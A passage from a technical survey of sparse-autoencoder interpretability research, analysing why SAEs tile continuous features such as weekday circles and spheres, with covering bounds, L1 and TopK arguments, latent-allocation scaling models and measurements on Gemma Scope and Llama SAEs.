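The same trade-off is much steeper for features with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general lower bound. Let $d_f$ be the subspace dimension of a feature, $t$ the length of its values and $k$ the number of latents that may be active for it. Let $N$ be the smallest number of directions for which every value lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. If $k$ is less than $d_f$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

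$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_f-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on the feature's shape and on $k$, but not on the error. Once $k$ reaches $d_f$, a basis of $d_f$ directions gives zero error.

For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires about ten times as many latents (from 32 to 315, for example). The constants differ slightly because Dalili and Mahdavi let latents take negative values. Each direction then covers a whole line instead of a ray, so 16 and 158 latents are enough for the same two errors. Allowing negative values only makes covering easier, so the lower bound also holds for ordinary, nonnegative latents.

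The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace, and the values within $\varepsilon$ of it form a band on the sphere of radius $t$. The band's share of the sphere is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d_f-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ of $N$ directions, so the bands can cover the feature only if $N^k (\varepsilon/t)^{d_f-k}$ exceeds some constant. Taking the $k$th root gives the bound on $N$.

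The exponent falls quickly as the budget rises:

| Subspace dimension | Active latents for the feature | Growth in the bound when the error must be ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2 | 3.2 times |
| 8 | 1 | 10 million times |
| 8 | 2 | 1,000 times |
| 8 | 4 | 10 times |
| 8 | 7 | 1.4 times |

These rates are close to the best possible. In *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018) studied how many directions a dictionary needs to approximate every vector in a space well using only $k$ of them. They found lower and upper bounds with the same exponent, though the upper bound applies only for $k$ up to a third of the dimension.

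The construction for the upper bound also helps explain the exponent. It splits the space into $k$ equal parts, covers the sphere in each part with its own directions, and uses one direction from each. With eight dimensions and two active latents, each part has four dimensions and its sphere is a three-dimensional surface, so covering it takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^3$ directions. The exponent is therefore the dimension of the sphere in each part, where only one latent is active.

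Mulayoff and Michaeli obtained the same exponent for dictionaries that only need to represent most random vectors in a high-dimensional space well. This is relevant to SAEs because they are trained on average error, which can stay low even if they reconstruct a few inputs badly.

### Which features the bound covers

The large exponents apply only to features that fill enough of their subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that, at some length $t$, the feature's values include every direction within some angle of a central one. In two dimensions, a full circle and an arc both meet this condition. A helix in three dimensions doesn't, because a curve covers no area on a sphere. A ring with overtones, the shape that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months, doesn't meet it either.

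Tiling curves like these takes far fewer latents than their subspace dimension suggests. If latents point at places spaced $2\varepsilon$ apart along a curve, every point on the curve lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of their rays. With one latent active at a time, the number of latents needed is therefore about the curve's length divided by $2\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve bends through.

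If weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, a sparse autoencoder needs no more than seven latents to represent them. The bound is therefore a reason to expect unlimited splitting only for continuous features.

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the result to activations that contain several features at once. Let $s$ be the largest number of features present, $\eta$ the largest size of the noise and $\mu$ the largest cosine between directions in two different features' subspaces. The bound then holds with $\varepsilon$ replaced by

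$$\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t .$$

The added terms allow for noise and other features that happen to contribute in the right plane. They also limit how many latents the bound can require. With four features present, a cosine of 0.05 and no noise, the interference term is $0.2t$. The bound for an error of $0.01t$ is then the same as the bound for an error of $0.21t$ on a feature on its own. For a circle with one active latent, this is 21 times lower than the bound for an error of $0.01t$ without interference.

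A more serious restriction is that the extension requires the SAE to use at most $k$ latents for the entire activation, where $k$ is less than the dimension of the single feature in question. A circle is two-dimensional, so the SAE could use only one latent in total. The SAEs that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 use between 30 and 240, so the theorem doesn't cover circles in them. For such SAEs, the argument for budget pressure depends on features sharing the budget, as in the two-circle example, where using a second latent for one feature leaves one fewer for another.

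They also compared the bound with real activations, using 726 of a GPT-2 SAE's reconstructions for time-related words. Ten dimensions account for 90% of the variance in these reconstructions. They approximated each reconstruction by scaling the best single direction from a set of $N$ time-related decoder directions. The largest error fell slowly as $N$ grew. This fits the theory, because an exponent of nine means that halving the error takes about 500 times as many directions. But the test is weak, because the largest error depends only on the worst-approximated example.

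### The L1 penalty on a circle

Now suppose any number of latents may be active, but the SAE's training loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of their values. The following calculation is not from any of the papers discussed here, and it needs only trigonometry.

Take $N$ evenly spaced latents, with an angle $g = 2\pi/N$ between neighbours, and a point on the unit circle at an angle $\delta$ from one latent and $g - \delta$ from the next. The cheapest exact reconstruction uses those two latents, with values

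$$\frac{\sin(g-\delta)}{\sin g} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sin\delta}{\sin g}, \qquad\text{which add up to}\qquad \frac{\cos(\delta - g/2)}{\cos(g/2)} .$$

Averaging the sum over all positions between the two latents gives

$$\text{average L1 cost} = \frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}.$$

| Latents on the circle | Average cost | Cost at the worst point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
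| 8 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.009 |

The total activation needed to reconstruct a point on the circle is at least 1, because the reconstruction has length 1 and each unit of activation adds at most one unit of length. Joining the tips of the latents' directions forms a polygon inside the circle, and the total activation needed for a point is the factor by which this polygon would have to grow to reach it. A square falls well short of the circle at the middle of each side, but a 24-sided polygon nearly coincides with it.

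Adding latents around the circle reduces total activation because points align better with the nearest latents. A point at 45 degrees needs 0.71 of "right" and 0.71 of "up", for a total of 1.41, while a latent aimed straight at it would need only 1. The reduction doesn't come from having fewer active latents, since almost every point needs two whether the circle has four latents or 24.

On a continuous circle, there is always something to gain from another latent. If the gaps between neighbouring latents are $g_1, \dots, g_N$, each smaller than 180 degrees, the average cost is

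$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tan(g_i/2).$$

A new latent splits one gap into two. Since $\tan(a+b)$ is greater than $\tan a + \tan b$ for positive angles whose sum is less than 90 degrees, the total falls wherever in the gap the new latent goes.

However, the gains soon become tiny. Going from four latents to eight lowers the sparsity penalty by 17%, and going from eight to 24 lowers it by another 5%. Adding any number of latents beyond 24 lowers it by less than 0.6% in total. For seven isolated weekdays, the gains stop at seven latents, when the penalty reaches 1.

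The L1 penalty is probably the more important of the two pressures in the Mistral 7B SAE that Engels and colleagues searched for circles. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, this SAE has ReLU latents and an L1 penalty, with about 285 latents active on each input. Many TopK SAEs allow fewer active latents, which leaves less room for a second latent on a circle.

### Why a basis is not the cheapest dictionary

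Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the L1 penalty has the same effect in any number of dimensions. They take a feature whose values are spread evenly over the full sphere of radius $t$ in its subspace, and a decoder whose directions $v_1, \dots, v_{d_f}$ form a basis at right angles. They again allow negative activations, so two directions do the work of the four latents in the circle example. For each input, the activations minimise

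$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j| .$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be optimised separately. If $x_j$ is the input's coordinate along $v_j$, the best $a_j$ is $x_j$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$, or exactly zero if $x_j$ is smaller than $\lambda$ in size. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. When every coordinate is larger than $\lambda$, the reconstruction falls short by $\lambda$ in each one. For inputs with all coordinates positive, the residual is

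$$r = \lambda\,(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_{d_f}).$$

Next, add one more direction to the decoder, the diagonal $\tilde{d} = (v_1 + \dots + v_{d_f})/\sqrt{d_f}$. Its inner product with the residual is $\lambda\sqrt{d_f}$. Using a small amount $c$ of it lowers the squared-error term by $c\lambda\sqrt{d_f} - c^2/2$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda c$. The net saving is

$$c\,\lambda\big(\sqrt{d_f} - 1\big) - \frac{c^2}{2},$$

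which is positive for small $c$ whenever the feature has at least two dimensions. It is largest at $c = \lambda(\sqrt{d_f}-1)$, where it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2(\sqrt{d_f}-1)^2$.

Inputs that don't benefit can leave the new direction at zero, so their loss doesn't rise. The average loss therefore falls, even though the basis already spanned the whole subspace. The argument works only if $\lambda$ is less than $t/\sqrt{d_f}$, since otherwise no input would have every coordinate above the threshold. With small changes, it works for any direction in the subspace other than a basis direction or its opposite.

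The proof understates how much the loss can fall because it keeps the old activations fixed. On the unit circle with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss at 45 degrees is 0.131 with only the two basis latents. Adding the diagonal latent as in the proof lowers it by about 0.001. Re-optimizing all the activations instead lowers it by 0.036, because the diagonal latent can then replace the two basis latents entirely.

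An SAE's width is fixed during training, so Dalili and Mahdavi also considered a basis whose spare latents are copies of basis directions. Turning one of the copies towards the diagonal, even by an arbitrarily small angle, lowers the average loss. This basis is therefore not a local minimum, and optimisation can keep lowering the loss by moving from it towards tiling.

In higher dimensions, a basis is further from minimizing the L1 norm of the activations. For values spread over a sphere of radius one, exact reconstruction from a basis requires an average L1 norm of 1.27 in two dimensions, 1.5 in three and about 3.2 in 16, while the minimum remains 1. But each new latent lowers the loss for a smaller share of the inputs. When $\lambda$ is small, adding the diagonal direction lowers it for about half of the inputs on a circle and about a fifth of them in 16 dimensions. To get close to the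 minimum in 16 dimensions, an SAE would need an enormous number of latents, because nearly every input would need one pointing almost straight at it.

### What the encoder can achieve

These results assume that the activations are optimal for each input, whereas a real SAE computes its activations in one step. The average loss in the proof is therefore a lower bound for any SAE with the same decoder. Extra directions lower this bound, but a trained encoder may not be able to reach it.

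With four latents on a circle, the encoder can perform soft thresholding exactly. Each latent takes one coordinate or its negative, subtracts $\lambda$ and applies ReLU.

With eight latents, a ReLU encoder can't produce the exact reconstruction with the lowest sparsity penalty. In that reconstruction, each latent's value comes to a sharp point at its own direction and falls to zero at its neighbours' directions. On a circle, a ReLU encoder can produce only a rounded bump of the form $A\cos\delta + b$, cut off at zero. A bump with the correct peak height and end points is 37% too high halfway between two latents. Training can find a better compromise, but part of the theoretical reduction in the penalty is lost.

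Real SAEs will probably tile less readily than the theory implies. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a unit circle. They found that tiling lowered the loss only slightly, and that it stopped once the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof doesn't cover that variation, because every value on their sphere has the same length.

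### A fixed price for each active latent

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) attributes both pressures to how an SAE measures sparsity. The paper starts from the earlier model of an activation as a sum of a few features, each in its own $b$-dimensional subspace. It adds Gaussian noise and assumes that a feature, when present, takes a random value inside a ball.

From this they derive the most probable explanation of an activation, given the features' subspaces, which minimises half the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each feature present. The penalty doesn't depend on how many of a feature's coordinates are non-zero, so it is the same for every point on a circle. A flat SAE counts latents instead, so representing a $b$-dimensional feature faithfully uses $b$ of its allowed active latents.

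In a remark after the proof, Fel and colleagues conclude that an SAE can activate fewer latents by using a single direction for each small region of a feature's shape. They argue that as the sparsity budget tightens, the optimal flat solution covers each feature with many such directions. They don't prove this step, but it is easy to check on a circle.

Suppose each active latent adds a penalty of 0.01, in the same units as squared error. Activating a second latent is worthwhile only if it removes more error than that, and the error it can remove is $\sin^2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the angle to the nearest latent. With 32 latents on the circle, $\sin^2\delta$ never reaches 0.01, so one active latent is the best choice everywhere, and the penalty plus the remaining error averages 0.013. With four latents, most points need two active latents, and the average total is 0.019. If the penalty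 is higher, fewer latents on the circle are enough to make one active latent the best choice everywhere. For example, eight are enough at a penalty of 0.15.

Fel and colleagues apply this explanation to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each of these neurons responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and SAE latents trained on the same network divide the orientations even more finely. The argument may well explain the latents, but it explains the neurons less well because no SAE produced them. Fel and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work in which tiling is the best solution to a different problem, preserving the similarities between inputs. Sparsity is therefore a sufficient reason for tiling a circle, but it may not be the only one.

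### TopK without an L1 penalty

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so Dalili and Mahdavi's second proof doesn't apply to it. Their covering bound matters only when a feature gets fewer active latents than it has dimensions. They say their analysis doesn't show that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary, and in one of their experiments it mostly didn't.

Researchers built synthetic activations in 768 dimensions from 256 known features of 1 to 16 dimensions each, with four features present at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of what the SAE contributed in each feature's subspace.

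| Dimensions of the feature | Latents used, budget of 64 | Latents used, budget of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as it would if each axis had one latent for each direction. Sixty-four active latents are just enough for four 16-dimensional features. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved that number, the 16-dimensional features spread over hundreds of latents, while features with fewer dimensions hardly changed.

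The jump supports the idea that a tight budget causes fragmentation, and that the features with the most dimensions fragment first. But the SAE didn't tile those features well, since the share of their variance it explained fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. The count of 647 latents includes any that contribute to the subspace, so some may belong mainly to other features and overlap with it by accident.

A smaller experiment in the same paper had a different result. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 256 latents, four of them active, on a noisy circle and a noisy helix. Each latent responded to only a local stretch of the shape. Four active latents are more than enough for a circle's two dimensions or a helix's three, so neither the covering bound nor the L1 penalty can explain these local responses.

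The TopK selection rule may explain why a circle is split across many latents. When many latents have directions in the same plane and k = 4, the four selected tend to be those closest to the input, so each latent is active only near its own direction. Reconstruction can still be accurate, and the extra latents don't increase the loss as long as they aren't needed to represent other features.

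## When tiling stops, and what it costs rarer features

Researchers fix an SAE's width before training, so every latent that goes to one feature is unavailable to the rest. Extra latents on a circle do no harm if the SAE has no better use for them. Otherwise, rare features are the most likely to go unrepresented, because missing one raises the average loss only slightly.

Michaud and colleagues worked out how serious this could become by treating SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. They adapted the math from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which models how neural networks divide their capacity among parts of a task.

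### Dividing a fixed number of latents

Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs that contain feature $i$, and $n_i$ the number of latents the SAE gives it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the lowest average loss that $n_i$ latents can achieve on that feature, counting both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The total loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

and the best SAE of width $N$ is the one whose $n_i$ make this sum smallest.

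Splitting the loss by feature in this way requires strong assumptions. Each latent must be specific, meaning it is active only when its own feature is present, and its decoder direction must lie inside that feature's subspace. The subspaces of different features must be at right angles. Under these conditions, the total squared error is the sum of the features' squared errors, by Pythagoras' theorem, and the total sparsity penalty is the sum of their sparsity penalties.

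Real SAEs violate these assumptions, because absorption breaks specificity and superposition breaks orthogonality. Michaud and colleagues make both assumptions anyway for convenience. The model also requires the penalty to be a sum over latents, such as L1. In a TopK SAE, features that occur together compete for a limited number of active latents, so the loss can't be split into a separate term for each feature.

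The simplest case has only on–off features with one direction each. Such a feature costs 1 if it has no latent and $\lambda$ if it has one, and a second latent saves nothing. The best SAE therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. If frequencies fall with rank as

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

the loss from features that still lack a latent shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. This fits two things that researchers had already seen: loss falls roughly as a power of width, and SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

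### Two regimes

A sparse autoencoder can keep assigning latents to a feature with a continuous shape, because each new latent may lower the loss on that feature a little further. Suppose the loss on every feature follows $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. A small $\beta$ means the loss falls slowly but keeps falling as many more latents are added.

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. The saving from one more latent, $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, must therefore be equal for every feature that has any. Solving for $n_i$ gives

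$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the total width. A feature whose share would be less than about one latent goes undiscovered. The number of discovered features, $D$, is therefore the rank at which $\kappa D^{-\gamma} = 1$, so $D = \kappa^{1/\gamma}$.

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ keeps growing with the number of terms, approximately as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $\kappa = D^{\gamma}$ gives the total width, $N \approx D/(1-\gamma)$, and hence

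$$D \approx \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\, N .$$

The number of features an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, a large SAE discovers one feature for every four latents. The total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as it does with on–off features.

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the sum converges to a constant, so $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $N$ and

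$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

The exponent is now less than 1, so the number of features per latent falls towards zero as the SAE grows. The total loss falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, because most new latents refine common features.

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is $1.05/1.5 = 0.7$. Since $10^{0.7}$ is about 5, ten times as many latents find about five times as many features. By the formulas above, an SAE with a million latents would find about 7,500 features, and one with ten million would find about 37,500. The most common feature would take about a third of all the latents, and the ten most common would together take about 70%.

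A single continuous feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature follows a power law and all the others are on–off, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so latents all went to the continuous one. Setting the marginal savings equal reproduces the 3 million figure for $\beta = 0.05$. The same calculation shows that the imbalance builds up gradually, since an SAE with a million latents would still find about 108,000 features, or 11% of its width.

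### Circles and hollow spheres

Whether SAEs are in this regime depends on what $L(n)$ looks like for actual shapes. Michaud and colleagues measured $L(n)$ by training SAEs of different widths on one synthetic shape at a time. They began with the ReLU SAEs on a unit circle, where tiling lowered the loss only slightly. As the number of latents grew from 4 to 8 to 24, the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent responded to a shorter arc. The loss stopped falling only after dozens of latents.

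Michaud and colleagues then tested hollow spheres in more dimensions, where every point is at distance 1 from the centre. The loss for the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. They estimated $\beta$ at about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, using the slope of the loss curves between 100 and 10,000 latents.

That estimate is probably too low for use in the allocation model, though the paper doesn't mention this. The measured loss includes the sparsity penalty, which adding latents can't remove. At the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for a point on the sphere is at least 0.0975, even when a latent points straight at it. This constant flattens the curve but doesn't affect where the next latent should go, which depends only on how much that latent would reduce the loss.

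A rough calculation gives the exponent for the part of the loss that can still fall. On a sphere in $d_f$ dimensions, $n$ evenly spread latents are separated by angles proportional to $n^{-1/(d_f-1)}$. The avoidable part of the L1 penalty is proportional to the square of that angle, so

$$\beta \approx \frac{2}{d_f - 1},$$

provided that the encoder can find the best activations. This has the same form as the exponent in Brill's model, which is a constant divided by the intrinsic dimension of the data.

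For eight dimensions, the formula gives $\beta = 0.29$ instead of 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would then find about seven times as many features, a milder loss than in the example above. For a circle, $\beta$ is 2, far above any plausible $\alpha$, so a circle can take a few dozen latents but shouldn't take a growing share of them as the SAE gets larger. With $\alpha = 0.5$, only spheres in six or more dimensions would take a growing share.

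### Why a varying radius stops the tiling

When Michaud and colleagues filled in the spheres, drawing points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss now stopped improving at about $2d_f$ latents. A signed basis has this many latents, with two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, like the right, up, left and down latents on the weekday circle. The loss of JumpReLU SAEs, which they trained with a different sparsity penalty, levelled off at about the same point. Dalili and Mahdavi also counted about two latents per dimension in their TopK SAEs when they allowed plenty of latents to be active at once.

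In the allocation model, a curve that levels off early acts like one with an infinite $\beta$, so the feature uses only $2d_f$ latents, and the rest remain available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime, because real features seem to vary in strength, as the cone-shaped weekday feature in GPT-2 does.

They don't explain why the tiling stops, and the L1 argument doesn't imply that it should. With any given set of directions, doubling a point's distance from the centre doubles its lowest possible L1 penalty, so adding directions should reduce that penalty by the same proportion at every radius. But this assumes the best activations for each input, and the tiling probably stops because the encoder can't produce them. The rest of this explanation is an inference that nobody has tested directly.

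A ReLU latent is active when its reading exceeds a fixed threshold. The reading grows with the input's length as well as its alignment with the latent's direction, so the width of the arc where the latent is active depends on the radius. For example, if eight latents on a circle of radius 1 are each active within 45 degrees of their own direction, their threshold is $\cos 45° = 0.71$. At radius 2, each is active within 69 degrees, so its arc overlaps more of the others. At radius 0.5, no reading exceeds 0.5, so none of the eight is ever active.

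Only a threshold of zero selects the same arc at every radius, and that arc is always half the circle. With thresholds of zero, extra latents no longer save anything. Suppose that latent $j$ has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$, where $w_j$ is its encoder direction, and that the SAE reconstructs every $x$ in the feature's subspace exactly. Subtracting the reconstruction of $-x$ from that of $x$ gives

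$$\sum_j (w_j \cdot x)\, d_j = 2x \quad\text{for every } x, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_j w_j \cdot d_j = 2 d_f .$$

If the feature's values point equally often in every direction, the average L1 penalty is proportional to $\sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert$. Each $d_j$ has length one, so $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is at least $w_j \cdot d_j$, and the sum is at least $2d_f$. A signed basis reaches this minimum with $2d_f$ latents. On a circle, that is four latents, and using more can't lower the average penalty any further.

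This explains where the plateau falls, but a trained SAE can use thresholds other than zero and might still gain a little by reserving some latents for the longest inputs. Michaud and colleagues tested only two cases, a fixed radius and a fourfold range of radii, so it isn't clear how much the radius must vary to stop the tiling.

If the explanation is right, it shouldn't apply to TopK SAEs. TopK keeps the latents with the largest readings, and doubling the radius doubles every reading, so it keeps the same latents at every radius. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent responded most strongly around the weekday feature in Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, the TopK SAE divided the space by angle, while the L1 SAE divided it with straight cuts. Michaud and colleagues' reassuring result covers only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Training TopK SAEs on their spheres would be a simple test of the explanation.

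### How fast real features become rare

Applying the model to a language model also requires $\alpha$, which nobody can observe directly. Michaud and colleagues estimated it using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. They ranked the latents in each of two SAEs by how often each latent was active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequencies fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one feature.

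That step conflicts with the paper's own formula. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, exponents of −0.74 and −0.57 give $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43. Both are below any positive $\beta$, so the same measurements would put these SAEs in the harmless regime.

Both readings are uncertain because latent frequencies are a poor measure of feature frequencies. Michaud and colleagues mention absorption, latents that combine several features, and tiling as possible distortions. Tiling would flatten the curve, because each latent that tiles a frequent feature is active on only some of that feature's inputs. The middle ranks also provide little evidence about the rarest features, which matter most here.

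They call their other estimate of $\alpha$ "highly speculative". If features are the units that a language model learns one at a time as it grows, the rate at which models improve with size should reflect how quickly those units become rare. Published estimates of that rate are 0.07 and 0.34. These values would put $\alpha$ close to some of the estimates of $\beta$ for high-dimensional spheres, so small errors in either could change which regime applies.

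Later work hasn't supplied a better value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework for testing SAEs on synthetic activations, makes feature frequencies follow a power law by default, but it bases this on how often concepts occur in natural data, not on measurements inside a model.

### Looking for crowded directions

Tiling should also be detectable in a trained SAE, because each latent on a finely tiled shape should have a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1.

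Michaud and colleagues checked this in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were much more similar than they would be among random directions, but few pairs were almost identical. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In one of these SAEs, with about 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. These pairs therefore weren't dividing a shape between them.

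The surviving latents were still unusual, since many responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a shape there during training and then shut down one latent of each pair when the two came too close, but their only evidence is the pattern itself.

They found more crowding in InceptionV1, where they trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 7,680 latents on one layer. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a neighbour with very high cosine similarity. This could be tiling, but it could also be duplication, because two copies of a latent that split its activation between them incur the same L1 penalty as one. Both the model and the type of SAE differ from the earlier case, so the comparison can't show which of them causes the extra crowding.

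The cosine test detects tiling of circles better than tiling of high-dimensional shapes. On a circle, evenly spaced neighbours exceed a cosine of 0.97 once there are 26 of them, so heavy tiling would be hard to miss. In eight dimensions, 10,000 directions placed at random on a sphere typically have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of only about 0.94, and an even arrangement would keep them further apart. The Gemma Scope result is therefore good evidence against SAEs using large numbers of latents on circles, but weaker evidence about high-dimensional shapes, which are the ones that could absorb latents without limit.

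Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the decoder directions of two published SAEs into clusters and compared the number of latents in each cluster with the number of dimensions that accounted for 80% of its variance. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. They interpret this as redundancy, but it is modest compared with the toy spheres, where thousands of latents shared eight dimensions or fewer. However, the median could be this low even if a few clusters were enormous, and in the allocation model a few very common features take most of the latents.

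### What loss curves can reveal

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime, because they don't know the true frequencies of features or the shapes that determine $\beta$. They are also unsure about curves that ripple through many dimensions, such as the one Karkada and colleagues derived for historical years. Nobody has measured how many latents an SAE would use for such curves.

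The closest later measurement is in *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026). They fitted curves of reconstruction error against width to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The fits give one overall exponent per layer, not separate values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the allocation model, this exponent equals the smaller of the two, so it is a lower bound on both but doesn't show which regime applies.

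The fitted exponent depends heavily on whether the curve has a floor, a level of error that extra width can't remove. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, Zaher and colleagues obtained exponents from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Taken at face value, the higher exponents would mean that $\beta$ is at least 0.38, well above the 0.05 from the toy spheres. But a part of the loss that fell as $N^{-0.05}$ would shrink by only 19% as the width grew 64-fold, from 16,000 to a million. Over that range it would look much like a floor, so the fitted floor could include error from heavily tiled features. The widest SAEs in the collection were also trained less relative to their size, which makes the end of the curve even harder to interpret.

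Zaher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096 on 150 synthetic manifolds. Among manifolds of intrinsic dimension seven or more, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature explained only 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width. If the same holds in language models, common features that vary in many independent ways are the most likely to crowd out rarer ones, while circles such as weekdays and months are unlikely to do so.

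## Capture, shattering and dilution in planted data and in Llama

Loss curves show how much an SAE gains from extra latents, but not how its latents divide up a particular shape. Bhalla and colleagues measured that division, first with planted shapes and then in Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that trained SAEs mostly dilute shapes, spreading each one over many overlapping latents. The planted tests support this more or less strongly depending on how many latents may be active, how many spare latents the SAE has and how the researchers count latents.

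### What counts as capture

Let $M$ be a shape with subspace dimension $k$. In the definition that Bhalla and colleagues use, an SAE captures $M$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if some fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents satisfies

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S} a_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } M .$$

The set must be the same for every point on the shape, although a latent in it may be inactive at some points. Seven latents that each represent one day of the week fail this test, because no two of them can rebuild all seven days.

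The four latents pointing right, up, left and down also fail to count as capture, but only because there are four of them. Latents can't be negative, so a shape that surrounds zero in $k$ dimensions needs at least $k+1$ latents. A limit of $2k$ would suit ordinary SAEs better, and the four-latent solution would then count as capture.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture is possible under three conditions:

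- The decoder contains $k$ directions that span the shape's subspace.
- The reconstruction error on the shape is at most $\lambda$.
- The decoder directions are incoherent, meaning that the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is below $1/(2k-1)$.

An ideal sparse decoder then captures the shape with an error at most proportional to $\lambda$. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere and 1/7 for a shape that needs four dimensions.

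The ideal decoder in the proof is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the latent best aligned with the activation, subtracts what that latent explains, and repeats this on the remainder, refitting the values of all the chosen latents at each step. Incoherence ensures that no latent outside the right set is ever the best aligned.

This condition is demanding because it applies to every pair of latents in the SAE. Even 512 random directions in 128 dimensions usually include a pair with a cosine of about 0.4, which is too high for a circle. Opposite latents such as "left" and "right" have a cosine of −1, so the guarantee doesn't cover the four-latent solution either. The guarantee suits latents that can take negative values.

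Unlike matching pursuit, a trained encoder computes every latent's activation in one pass, so it can't subtract what one latent has explained before choosing the next. Bhalla and colleagues call the resulting loss the amortization gap, and their theorem doesn't bound its size.

The theorem also assumes that training has already produced a suitable set of directions, so Dalili and Mahdavi describe their own result on the L1 penalty as complementary.

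### Telling shattering from dilution

To distinguish the regimes, Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are active together. For each pair of latents in a group $G$, they estimate a coupling $J_{ab}$, which is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. They then average the signs over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}) .$$

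| Regime | Latents in the group | Average sign $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | $\tau$ or more |
| Shattering | Far more than $k$ | $-\tau$ or less |
| Dilution | Far more than $k$ | Between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

The threshold $\tau$ can be anything from just above 0 to 1. Seven weekday latents that are never active together have a $\rho$ of −1, a clear case of shattering. Under dilution, the signs are mixed because latents that cover the same stretch of a shape are active together, while latents that cover distant stretches exclude each other.

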